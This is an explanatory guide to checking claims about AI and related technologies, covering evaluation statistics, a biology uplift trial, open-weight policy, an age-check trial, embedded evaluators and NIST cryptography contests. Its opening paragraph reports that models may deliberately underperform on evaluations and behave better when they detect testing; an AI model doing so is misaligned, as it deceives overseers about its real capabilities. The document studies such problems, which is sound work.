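A model can fail a test for reasons other than lack of ability. The task may be broken, the scaffold may be poor, or the testers may have stopped the model before it finished. Safety training may have made the model refuse, or it may have done badly on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on evaluations, and that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better when they do.

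Testers can rule out some of these explanations. To check the set-up, they can include a few tasks they already know the model can do. They can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and have an expert try to coach it to a correct answer. They can also plot success against the money or computing time they spent. If the curve was still rising when they stopped, the result is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

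A claim that models can't do something should include a date, a model version and a budget. "No model can design a useful evaluation" is too broad, but "In November 2026, METR's staff found none of the designs useful" is accurate.

Claims about safety often rest on a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of giving dangerous instructions each time someone asks. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

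(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p* the solution is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it also gave the limits on a detector's false positive rate. After 300 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

A 1% rate may be fine for a spelling tool, but it is high for something people can try repeatedly. Someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success.

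The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a safety tester reports 300 clean runs, six on each of 50 requests. If the model always responds to a given request in the same way, the repeats add no information, so the tester has only 50 independent trials and the limit is 6% instead of 1%.

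The trials also have to resemble real use. Three hundred polite requests in English are weak evidence of how the model will respond to a determined user who rewrites each request after seeing why the last one failed. If the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, all 300 runs share the same flaw, and more runs of the same kind won't fix it. When a submitter reports no failures, staff should ask how many different requests the trials covered, who wrote them, and whether the writers could learn from the model's earlier answers.

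### From a capability to a harm

Staff have to measure an AI system's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds compared with everything people could use without it, including search engines, textbooks and other AI models.

For a deliberate harm to happen, several steps must all succeed. A rough formula for the expected harm is

*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ × *D*

where *N* is the number of people who try, each *p* is the chance of getting through one step after completing the earlier ones, and *D* is the damage if they get through all of them. If AI makes one step 1.4 times as likely to succeed and changes nothing else, the expected harm is also 1.4 times as high. If it does this for two steps, the increase is almost twofold. How much either increase matters depends on the starting point. Going from one attack in a million years to 1.4 is a very different matter from going from ten a year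 to 14.

The choice of baseline can hide a growing risk. If a company compares each new model only with the one before, and each release raises the risk by 20%, every increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is about six times as high as at the start. Staff should ask for two comparisons, one with the tools available today and one with the tools available on a fixed date before the models existed.

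Biological weapons are the standard example of a claimed AI danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. The table shows which steps towards a biological attack the trial covers.

| Step | Evidence from Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|
| The model has the relevant knowledge | They cite benchmarks on which leading models outperform experts |
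| The user gets past the model's safeguards | None, because the models in the trial had their safety classifiers switched off |
| The user gets correct instructions and recognises them | Some. Models gave usable steps for growing cells but often wrong DNA sequences |
| The user carries out the laboratory work | Direct but imprecise evidence |
| The user obtains materials and sets up a laboratory | None, because the researchers provided both |
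| The user joins the steps into one project | None, because participants did the tasks separately |
| The user causes harm with the product | None |

A submitter can cite the benchmarks as evidence for the first row only, and the trial as evidence for part of the chain in models from 2025.

### The trial by Hong and colleagues

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 76 participants internet access with AI blocked, and gave the other 77 the same access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Both groups received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no other instruction. They had to work out which materials they needed from a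 list that included irrelevant ones.

The trial's five tasks together imitated the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

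Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures".

The interval includes both a cut in the success rate to a quarter and an increase of more than two and a half times, so the trial does not show that AI gives novices no help. The estimate is this imprecise because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed at least 250 people in each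 group, more than three times as many as they had.

"No significant difference" means the test didn't find convincing evidence of an effect. To show that an effect is small, a body should decide the largest effect it could accept and then check whether the whole interval lies below it. This trial is reassuring about these tasks and models if the body could accept a threefold increase in success, but it doesn't settle the question if the limit is a 1.5-fold increase.

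The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in the registered analysis of all participants, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

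The researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial because completion was so low, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A submitter who told a regulator that "AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed" would hide both that choice and the uncertainty interval. Taken together, though, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none. They are also evidence against the most alarming claims, at least for the models and tasks in the trial.

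Some of the participants' experiences help explain the modest effect. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. During the study, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. This may be because novices didn't know what to ask or couldn't spot a wrong answer, in which case more skilled users might get more help.

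The study was reasonably independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Registering the main measure in advance also made it harder to pick a convenient result.

### How quickly a trial goes out of date

The trial ended in August 2025, the paper appeared in February 2026, and by December 2026 the models in it were more than a year old. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out partway through the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, and mention newer biology software that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences. Wrong sequences were one of the main obstacles for participants.

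A finding that a model gave novices little help goes out of date faster than a finding that it helped them a lot. If an old model clearly helped, a newer one probably does too, unless its developer has added better safeguards, but an old model's failure to help is weak evidence that its successors won't. Parts of that result could still last for years, because a better chatbot may not do much for someone who needs to see how to handle a pipette.

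METR's studies of programmers show how fast such a result can change. In its first trial, AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. A follow-up suggested that newer models sped them up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to work without it. The remaining tasks were those where AI helped least, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the data showed. Other developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to interpret the time spent on any one task.

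Biology trials may have the same problem as people get used to AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the control group's devices, but 4 of the group's 76 members still reported using it occasionally. A body that expects to need an uplift trial should prepare the laboratory, tasks and ethical approval in advance, so that it can test a new model within weeks. It should also run a larger pilot to find tasks that a reasonable share of novices can complete.

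### The NTIA report on open-weight models

President Biden's executive order on AI required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to advise the White House in 2024 on the benefits and risks of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take them back.

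NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* draws partly on public comments that NTIA invited in early 2024. One of them, the Abundance Institute think tank's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), supported openness by citing a finding that 96% of reviewed software projects contained open-source code. The figure came from Synopsys, which reviewed its customers' code, so the projects may not be typical. More importantly, the figure covers ordinary software. It shows that industry relies on open code, but it isn't evidence of whether releasing a powerful model's weights helps criminals.

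NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) assessed marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add compared with closed models and other technology. On public safety, it considered whether models could help non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or automate cyberattacks. The comparison was hard to make, partly because there was little technical understanding of how well closed models' safeguards worked. If users can easily defeat those safeguards, opening the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

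Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". NTIA also acknowledged that its report offered relatively little insight into future models. It considered three policies: restricting the weights, continuing to evaluate the models while preparing to respond, and accepting and promoting openness. NTIA chose the second and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and then act if necessary, which could include restricting access to a model.

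The advocacy group Public Knowledge summarised the report as finding "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions". That summary is fair, but the report did not find that open models are safe. NTIA had little evidence either way and decided against recommending restrictions while it waited for more.

People who favour restrictions can object that waiting is riskier for open weights than for most products. If monitoring finds a danger after a release, the government can restrict the next model, but copies of the first are already on thousands of computers, so monitoring would have to happen before release to be of much use. They can also object that the marginal-risk test puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because the best evidence of a rare catastrophe may come only when it happens.

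Supporters of openness also complain that developers who plan to build on open models can't know what evidence would lead the government to restrict those models, since NTIA offered only high-level guidance on that. Restrictions would also have had definite drawbacks in 2024, such as making it harder for outside researchers to study models, whereas the harms of openness were mostly forecasts.

NTIA's decision was reasonable given what it knew, but it could work only if the government kept measuring and said in advance which results would change the decision. For instance, the government could have committed to reconsider if a trial showed that an open model doubled novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks. Hong and colleagues later ran a trial of roughly that kind, but they compared AI with the internet, so their result can't separate the effect of open weights from the effect of AI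 in general. They switched off the safety classifiers, which makes their closed models a little more like open ones.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that prompted the 2024 report, and that July his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August, and METR has measured time horizons for that model and for several Chinese open-weight ones. Officials who cite the report today should do so for its method, because its judgement of the evidence concerned models that are now more than two years old.

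## Getting the data and having the test repeated

If a claim still matters after staff have traced its number and checked the arithmetic, they need the submitter's help to check it further. The table lists five requests and their rough costs, starting with the cheapest.

| Request | What it can expose | Cost to the public body |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Unsuitable test material, an old version of the product, no comparison | Hours |
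| The raw results, one line per item | Wrong sums, dropped cases, a threshold chosen afterwards, one group with far more errors | Days |
| A re-run by the submitter while staff watch | Results that don't come out the same way twice, adjustments by hand, a version that isn't the one on sale | Days, plus preparation |
| The data and code | Wrong labels, bugs, test items that were also in the training data | Weeks of a specialist's time |
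| An independent test on unseen data | A product that works only on the submitter's own material | Months, and sometimes millions of dollars |

The raw results usually give staff the most information for the effort of getting them. If each line gives the true answer, the product's score and the group the item belongs to, staff can recalculate the error rates at any threshold without seeing how the product works. Watching the submitter repeat the test adds less than it seems to, because the submitter still supplies the data. Staff can make the repeat test more informative by recording the exact version of the product and bringing some test items of their own.

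A small independent test can refute a claim. Suppose a vendor claims its detector has a false positive rate of 2%, and staff run 200 new harmless items through it. They should expect about four false alarms. If they get 12, the claim is almost certainly wrong for that kind of material, since a true rate of 2% would produce 12 or more false alarms in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. Confirming the claim takes many more items, because four false alarms in 200 would be compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 5%.

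### When the submitter refuses

A submitter may claim trade secrecy, sometimes with good reason. Code and model weights can be valuable secrets, and test data may include people's faces or medical records. But a company can disclose how often its product is wrong without revealing its method. Staff should therefore narrow the request before giving up. They can ask for the four counts alone, inspect the data on the company's premises, have a third party hold the data under a confidentiality agreement, or send their own test items for the company to process.

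If the submitter refuses all of these, staff should record the refusal and treat the figure as unsupported, but not as false, because small firms and charities may lack the staff to respond and some contracts forbid disclosure. The next step depends on who submitted the claim and what they want. If a vendor wants its product approved, the regulator can reasonably tell it to produce the evidence or go without approval. If a whistleblower warns of a danger but can't share the files, the regulator has a reason to run its own test.

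### A vendor's claim that failed in a hospital

One well-known replication concerned software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold the software to hundreds of hospitals and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold examined, the software identified a third of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

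Wong and colleagues could test Epic's model without its code because the Michigan hospital had records of the model's scores and of what happened to the patients. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. A regulator can often find a customer with similar records, and asking for them costs much less than building a new test.

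### Legal powers to obtain evidence

US advertising law puts the burden of proof on the company. The FTC expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. Many FTC orders demand "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which generally means tests that qualified people conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The Workado order applied a similar standard to AI detectors. The FTC can also compel a company to hand over documents during an investigation. These powers cover what companies tell customers, so they may not cover a figure that appears only in a comment to another agency. Staff at that agency should check whether the submitter also uses the figure in its advertising.

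The Information Quality Act, which Congress passed in 2000, lets people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. Under the White House budget office's guidelines, an agency that publishes influential scientific or statistical information must disclose enough about its data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the result within an acceptable margin of error. If privacy or trade secrets prevent this, the agency should run especially rigorous checks itself and disclose what they were. These rules don't cover a company's comment unless the agency adopts it.

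The act is weak because the agency judges correction requests about its own work. In 2006 a federal appeals court held, in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt*, that the act gives nobody an enforceable right to accurate information. No known correction request has concerned an AI performance figure. The reproducibility guidelines are still useful because a commenter can cite them when asking an agency to release the data behind a number.

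The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose AI models. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand a provider's technical documentation and other information it needs to assess compliance, including at the request of the EU's scientific panel. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Providers can't refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, because the Commission has to keep such information confidential.

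A provider that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They don't extend to a company that sells only a deepfake detector or an age check.

### Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial

In late 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law requiring social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The government chose the most expensive kind of check on the technology that platforms might use, and paid about A$6.5 million for a trial. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that certifies age checks, ran the trial with KJR, an Australian consultancy.

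The trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. Some read a date of birth from a document, some estimated age from a face or hand movements, and others inferred it from facts such as account history. According to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part B Methodology & Ethics* (2025), about 1,250 to 1,300 people took part in tests at 11 schools in five states and territories. None of the schools was in New South Wales, the most populous state. The testers also used mystery shoppers, who tried the products as customers would, and ran sets of photographs through the software automatically.

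The scheme set a minimum of 1,067 participants, to get a margin of error of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula is

*n* = *Z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *Z* is 1.96, *E* is the margin of error and *p* is the proportion being measured, which the calculation assumes to be 0.5. The scheme published the formula without *p*(1 − *p*). In that form it gives about 4,268, so the formula is wrong but the number is right. A bigger problem is that the calculation applies to a single percentage from a random sample. Pupils at 11 schools that agreed to take part aren't a random sample of Australians, and this law depends mainly on how well the products judge people close to 16.

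The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D Age Estimation* (2025) gives two totals for the facial image tests, 27,457 and 28,514, and states that most samples came from schools. But the scheme's released data file has 28,514 records, of which 4,728 came from schools, 746 from mystery shoppers and 23,040 from batches of photographs. Anyone relying on the results should ask where the photographs came from, because vendors may have trained their software on them.

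### How well the software judged people near 16

The scheme pooled the results of six vendors for an age limit of 16.

| True age | Tests | Judged to be 16 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 1,438 | 25% |
| 13 | 1,245 | 38% |
| 14 | 1,329 | 59% |
| 15 | 374 | 73% |
| 16 | 770 | 86% |
| 17 | 901 | 91% |
| 18 | 1,987 | 98% |

If the software were used alone with the limit set at 16, it would let in almost three-quarters of 15-year-olds and turn away about one in seven 16-year-olds. The 15-year-olds matter most here, but they had the fewest tests, with 374 in total, or about 62 per vendor. The margin of error for a single vendor's product would therefore be around 11 percentage points.

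As a group, the products on offer performed worse than the table suggests, because the scheme left out two vendors for "consistent poor performance", saying they would unfairly skew the results. Leaving them out makes sense for finding out what good products can do, but the table doesn't show what a platform might get if it chose a vendor from the trial. The accompanying text also gives different figures from the table for wrongly rejected users, with 8.5% instead of 13.9% at age 16 and 2.6% instead of 8.7% at 17.

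The Age Check Certification Scheme argues that expecting age estimation to enforce an exact limit is a misunderstanding, and it recommends a buffer. If the limit is 16, a platform could admit people whose estimated age is well above 16, refuse those well below it, and ask everyone in between for other proof. The scheme found that, for this limit, wrongful admissions "tend to zero" once the estimated age reaches 19 or 20.

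This is a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, but the published figures make "tend to zero" doubtful. The standard deviation of the estimates for 15-year-olds was 2.92 years. If the estimates follow a bell curve and 73% of them are 16 or more, the average estimate is about 17.8 and roughly a third are 19 or more. The same assumptions predict an average error of 3.0 years, which matches the published 3.02. The calculation pools six products, and the best would do better. Staff can avoid assuming a bell curve by counting how many 15-year-olds each product placed above 19, since the scheme released the individual results.

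### Whether the trial validated the vendors' claims

One of the trial's headline findings was that vendors' claims had been "independently validated against the project's evaluation criteria". Each vendor made its claims in a "practice statement" describing its own product. The scheme's staff reviewed these statements and, where necessary, revised them with the vendor before testing. They also interviewed vendors, read their websites and privacy policies, and tested products. They published a test report only after the vendor confirmed that it agreed with the findings.

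Letting a vendor correct factual errors is good practice, but requiring its agreement gives it a veto. Revising the statements before testing also makes the headline hard to interpret. If a vendor overstates what its product does and then tones the statement down on the testers' advice, the final statement may be accurate even though the original claim was not. By the scheme's own account, some statements needed clarifying or developing. It would have been more informative to keep the first versions, set a pass mark for each claim, and report how many passed.

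The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A Main Report* (2025) states the finding much more narrowly than the headline does. For products ready or nearly ready for sale, the practice statements "fairly reflected" what the technology could do, as far as the trial's criteria applied. The introduction says the trial was not meant to test whether every product works as claimed, and that the scheme did not evaluate all vendors in the same way. Vendors who want a record for their own product would need a separate audit and certification.

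So the headline doesn't follow from the work. The trial supports the weaker claim that the vendors' descriptions of their more mature products were broadly fair after revision. It also showed that many of the products run quickly on ordinary phones and computers. But a minister who read only the headline might think testers had confirmed each vendor's accuracy figures.

The scheme has an interest here too, because it sells certification and its chief executive directed the trial, which recommended developing certification for the industry. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the published error rates are unflattering to the products. The outside peer reviewer, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, endorsed the plan and wrote that it "looks set to deliver high quality results", but his published statement doesn't assess the results.

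### The privacy findings and an adviser's resignation

The trial's first headline was that age checks can be done "privately, efficiently and effectively". The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates privacy, had objected to similar wording in April 2025. Its staff told the scheme that phrases such as "privacy-preserving" implied that the products complied with Australian law, which nobody had assessed. They pointed out that under the trial's own plan, a comprehensive privacy assessment was "not feasible" and technical testing of privacy protection was out of scope. In June they warned other officials that the preliminary findings could mislead readers.

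The scheme dropped a draft statement that it had found "no evidence of exploitative data practices", and the final report states that the trial did not assess compliance with Australian law. But the scheme kept "privately" in the headline. *Australia privacy regulator flags age assurance trial claims* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the regulator still had "overarching concerns" about the privacy language when it saw the draft final report. The public learned of this only in April 2026, through a freedom of information request.

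John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in mid-August 2025 over the preliminary report and its press release. The final report, published about two weeks later, still lists him as a member. Pane argued that reading a company's privacy policy can't show how the company handles data, and that the trial was too lenient with vendors that kept children's data in case the police or a coroner asked for it.

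He was right that the trial didn't support a general finding of privacy. But he went too far in suggesting that the testers had relied on privacy policies alone, because they also compared the policies with what they observed while using the products. The testers also criticised companies for keeping data unnecessarily, although they blamed a lack of guidance from regulators. The trade publication Biometric Update complained that Pane's group had attacked the preliminary findings before the data were out. That was a fair point about timing, but the scheme had also announced its findings by then.

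The testers tried simple ways to get round the checks, such as uploading a still photograph or wearing a hat, although Pane and Biometric Update both treat such attempts as outside the trial's scope. The testers left out full security testing, and they did not measure whether any child was protected. The Australian Government nevertheless announced that the trial had found the technology "effective in protecting young Australians" from unsuitable content. It also said that the online safety regulator, eSafety, was considering the findings as it wrote its guidance for platforms, which face fines of up to A$49.5 million.

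### What happened after the rules took effect

eSafety surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the rules took effect on 10 December 2025 and again in March and April 2026. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* reports that the share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. But 81.5% had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks.

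News reports concentrated on the second figure, which measures use. *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (The News International, 2026) led with it, and *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a similar figure from another study, 85% of 12- to 15-year-olds after six months. However, the law restricts accounts, and people can watch videos on some platforms without one. The modest fall in accounts is therefore the better measure of compliance, while the use figure is a better guide to whether the law has achieved its purpose of changing what children see.

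These results are weak evidence of the technology's accuracy, because many platforms may not be using it at sign-up. In July 2026 KJR, which had helped to run the trial, published a test in which it opened 50 accounts with a declared age of 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check*, reports that nine of the ten platforms never asked for proof of age, while The News International's *Can Australia's under-16 social media ban really work?* (2026) reports that none did. Either way, most of the platforms accepted the declared age without proof at sign-up, although they may check some accounts later.

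Biometric Update therefore blames the platforms rather than the technology. The sign-up test supports that, but judging by the trial's own figures, face estimation alone would probably still have let in most 15-year-olds who tried. A good follow-up would have children of known ages, with their parents' consent, try to open accounts on platforms that do use the products, and count how many succeed.

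### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside testers of the most advanced AI models also depend on the company for access. Until recently, most had a few days or weeks of access before a release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

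OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

An evaluator inside the company can find things an outsider wouldn't know to ask about, such as a test the company ran and never reported. Anthropic's terms are better than those of the Australian trial, where vendors had to agree to the findings. But the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because those examiners work for a public authority that can penalise the bank, while METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

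A regulator who receives one of these reports should ask the evaluator what it requested but didn't get, whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusions, and how long the company delayed publication. A delay of two months can make a report on a new model much less useful. The regulator should also find out who pays the evaluator and whether the company can end the arrangement early.

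On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start work before they know what standards to apply. Auditing a company's internal controls is also different from testing its models. An audit can establish that the company followed its own testing procedure, but that procedure may still be too weak to find a dangerous capability.

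## Inviting outsiders to break the claim

In an adversarial review, a public body opens a claim or a system to outsiders and rewards anyone who can show that it fails. The claim passes only if nobody does so within a set period. Auditors and peer reviewers have less incentive to find flaws. An auditor works within an agreed scope and earns the same fee whatever the result. A peer reviewer loses nothing by missing a flaw and, because most reviews are anonymous, seldom gets public credit for finding one.

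### Setting the rules of attack

The organiser first decides what to disclose. Cryptographers usually publish everything about a scheme except the secret key, since a serious opponent will find out the rest anyway. Publishing a whole AI detector makes the test harder, because attackers can look for failures on their own computers, but it also helps people who want to evade the product later. As a compromise, the organiser can let attackers submit items and see only the verdicts, which is roughly what a paying customer could do.

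An open call attracts people with skills the organiser didn't know it needed, along with many poor entries. For some claims, such as those about weapons or child abuse images, the organiser has to restrict the attack to vetted people. The submitter's staff can take part, but they shouldn't judge the results.

The reward can be a publication instead of money. Academics attack ciphers because a break makes a good paper, but few journals would want a paper showing that one essay detector fails on nursing students' coursework, so the organiser would have to pay people to look for that failure. If a working bypass sells for more than the prize, the best attackers may keep quiet. The time allowed is also a compromise, because attackers may need months to develop a method, and by then the company may have replaced the product.

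The organiser also has to define what counts as a break before anyone starts. This is easy for a claim that something never happens, because one counterexample refutes it, but harder for a claim about a rate. If a vendor claims that its detector has a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker could run 10,000 human essays through it and submit the hundred or so that it flagged, but that is the number the claim predicts. It is better for attackers to name a kind of text on which they expect the detector to fail, such as laboratory reports by second-language writers, and for the organiser to collect a fresh sample. If the detector flags 10 of 200 new reports instead of the expected two, the claim is broken for that kind of text.

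### NIST's open competition

Cryptographic standards are the best-documented model. In December 2016 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited anyone to propose encryption and digital signature schemes that could withstand a future quantum computer. (A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it.) According to *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022), NIST received 82 submissions, accepted 69 and posted them online for public review. It kept 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Two years later it chose four to become standards and sent another four to a fourth round.

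NIST defined at the start what would count as a break. It specified what an attacker must be unable to do and set five strength categories based on how much computation an attack should need. Submitters could make minor changes between rounds, but they had to publish the revised design. Rival teams also had a reason to look for flaws in each other's work.

Two schemes failed very late. One of them, Rainbow, was among the last three signature finalists when Ward Beullens of IBM Research broke it in February 2022. Beullens reports in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that his attack recovered the secret key for the version with the lowest security level in an average of 53 hours on a standard laptop.

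*An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reports that the encryption scheme SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's standardization process on 5 July 2022. On 30 July, a post on NIST's discussion forum, *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), drew attention to Castryck and Decru's newly posted paper. Their program broke SIKE's lowest security level in about 62 minutes on a single processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the higher levels. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version, which the program did in about six minutes. The two researchers received the money, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*.

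These times cover only running the attacks, and exclude the years of training and research behind them. AI may be reducing the time needed for that earlier work. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that one of its researchers had developed with the company's Mythos Preview model against HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST signature contest. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack halved HAWK's key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find. If strength is measured in bits, as is usual, this is a severe loss, because each additional bit doubles the attacker's work.

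| Scheme | Public since | Stage when attacked | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2005 | Finalist | 53 hours on a laptop to run, at the lowest security level |
| SIKE | 2011, for the method underneath it | Fourth round | About an hour on one core to run at the lowest level, 20 at the highest |
| HAWK | 2022 | Third round of the later contest | 60 hours and about $100,000 to discover |

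The designers of HAWK withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack became public. But the newsletter qtonicquantum points out that they had known about the attack for weeks, because Anthropic had sent it to them in June. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* also describes asking academics to confirm the finding before publication. Organisers of an AI challenge could follow the same order by telling the submitter first, having someone else confirm the result, and then publishing it.

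The contest served its main purpose, since all three schemes failed before they became standards. NIST had not chosen Rainbow and had sent SIKE to another round for more analysis. But the failures came uncomfortably late. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz, quoted in The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*, noted that two schemes had reached the third round and then been broken on ordinary computers within six months. He wanted NIST to remain cautious because three of the four schemes it chose rest on relatively new mathematical assumptions. NIST hedged against this risk by choosing more than one type of scheme and calling for more submissions. Nine candidates from that later contest reached the third round in May 2026, after 18 months of public attack, according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature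 Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*.

An announced break needs vetting too. In late November 2026, people on social media claimed that AI had broken the widely used RSA encryption. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic then published four papers. One gave new ways for a quantum computer to attack two of NIST's new standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three supported the security of that family of schemes. Cryptographers measure an attack by the work it takes, so they could quickly see that this one was a theoretical advance and no immediate danger.

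### A warning that NIST did not act on

NIST had run open contests for earlier standards, but not for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator. Computers make secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. According to Kelsey's *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014), the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, supplied the design for a standard it was writing with NIST. NIST published that standard in 2006.

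In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that the design could contain a back door. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and the standard fixes two points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. At each step, the generator outputs most of the *x*-coordinate of the point *sQ*, and takes the *x*-coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. Suppose someone knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can reconstruct *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

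*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the generator's next secret number, from which the attacker can compute everything it will produce from then on. The output omits 16 bits, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Whoever chose *P* and *Q* could have arranged to know *d*, and nobody else would be able to tell.

Shumow and Ferguson did not show that anyone had *d*, and the generator stayed in the standard. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the back door was deliberate. NIST then told people to stop using the generator, and in April 2014 removed it from a draft of the revised standard, almost seven years after the warning (NIST, 2014).

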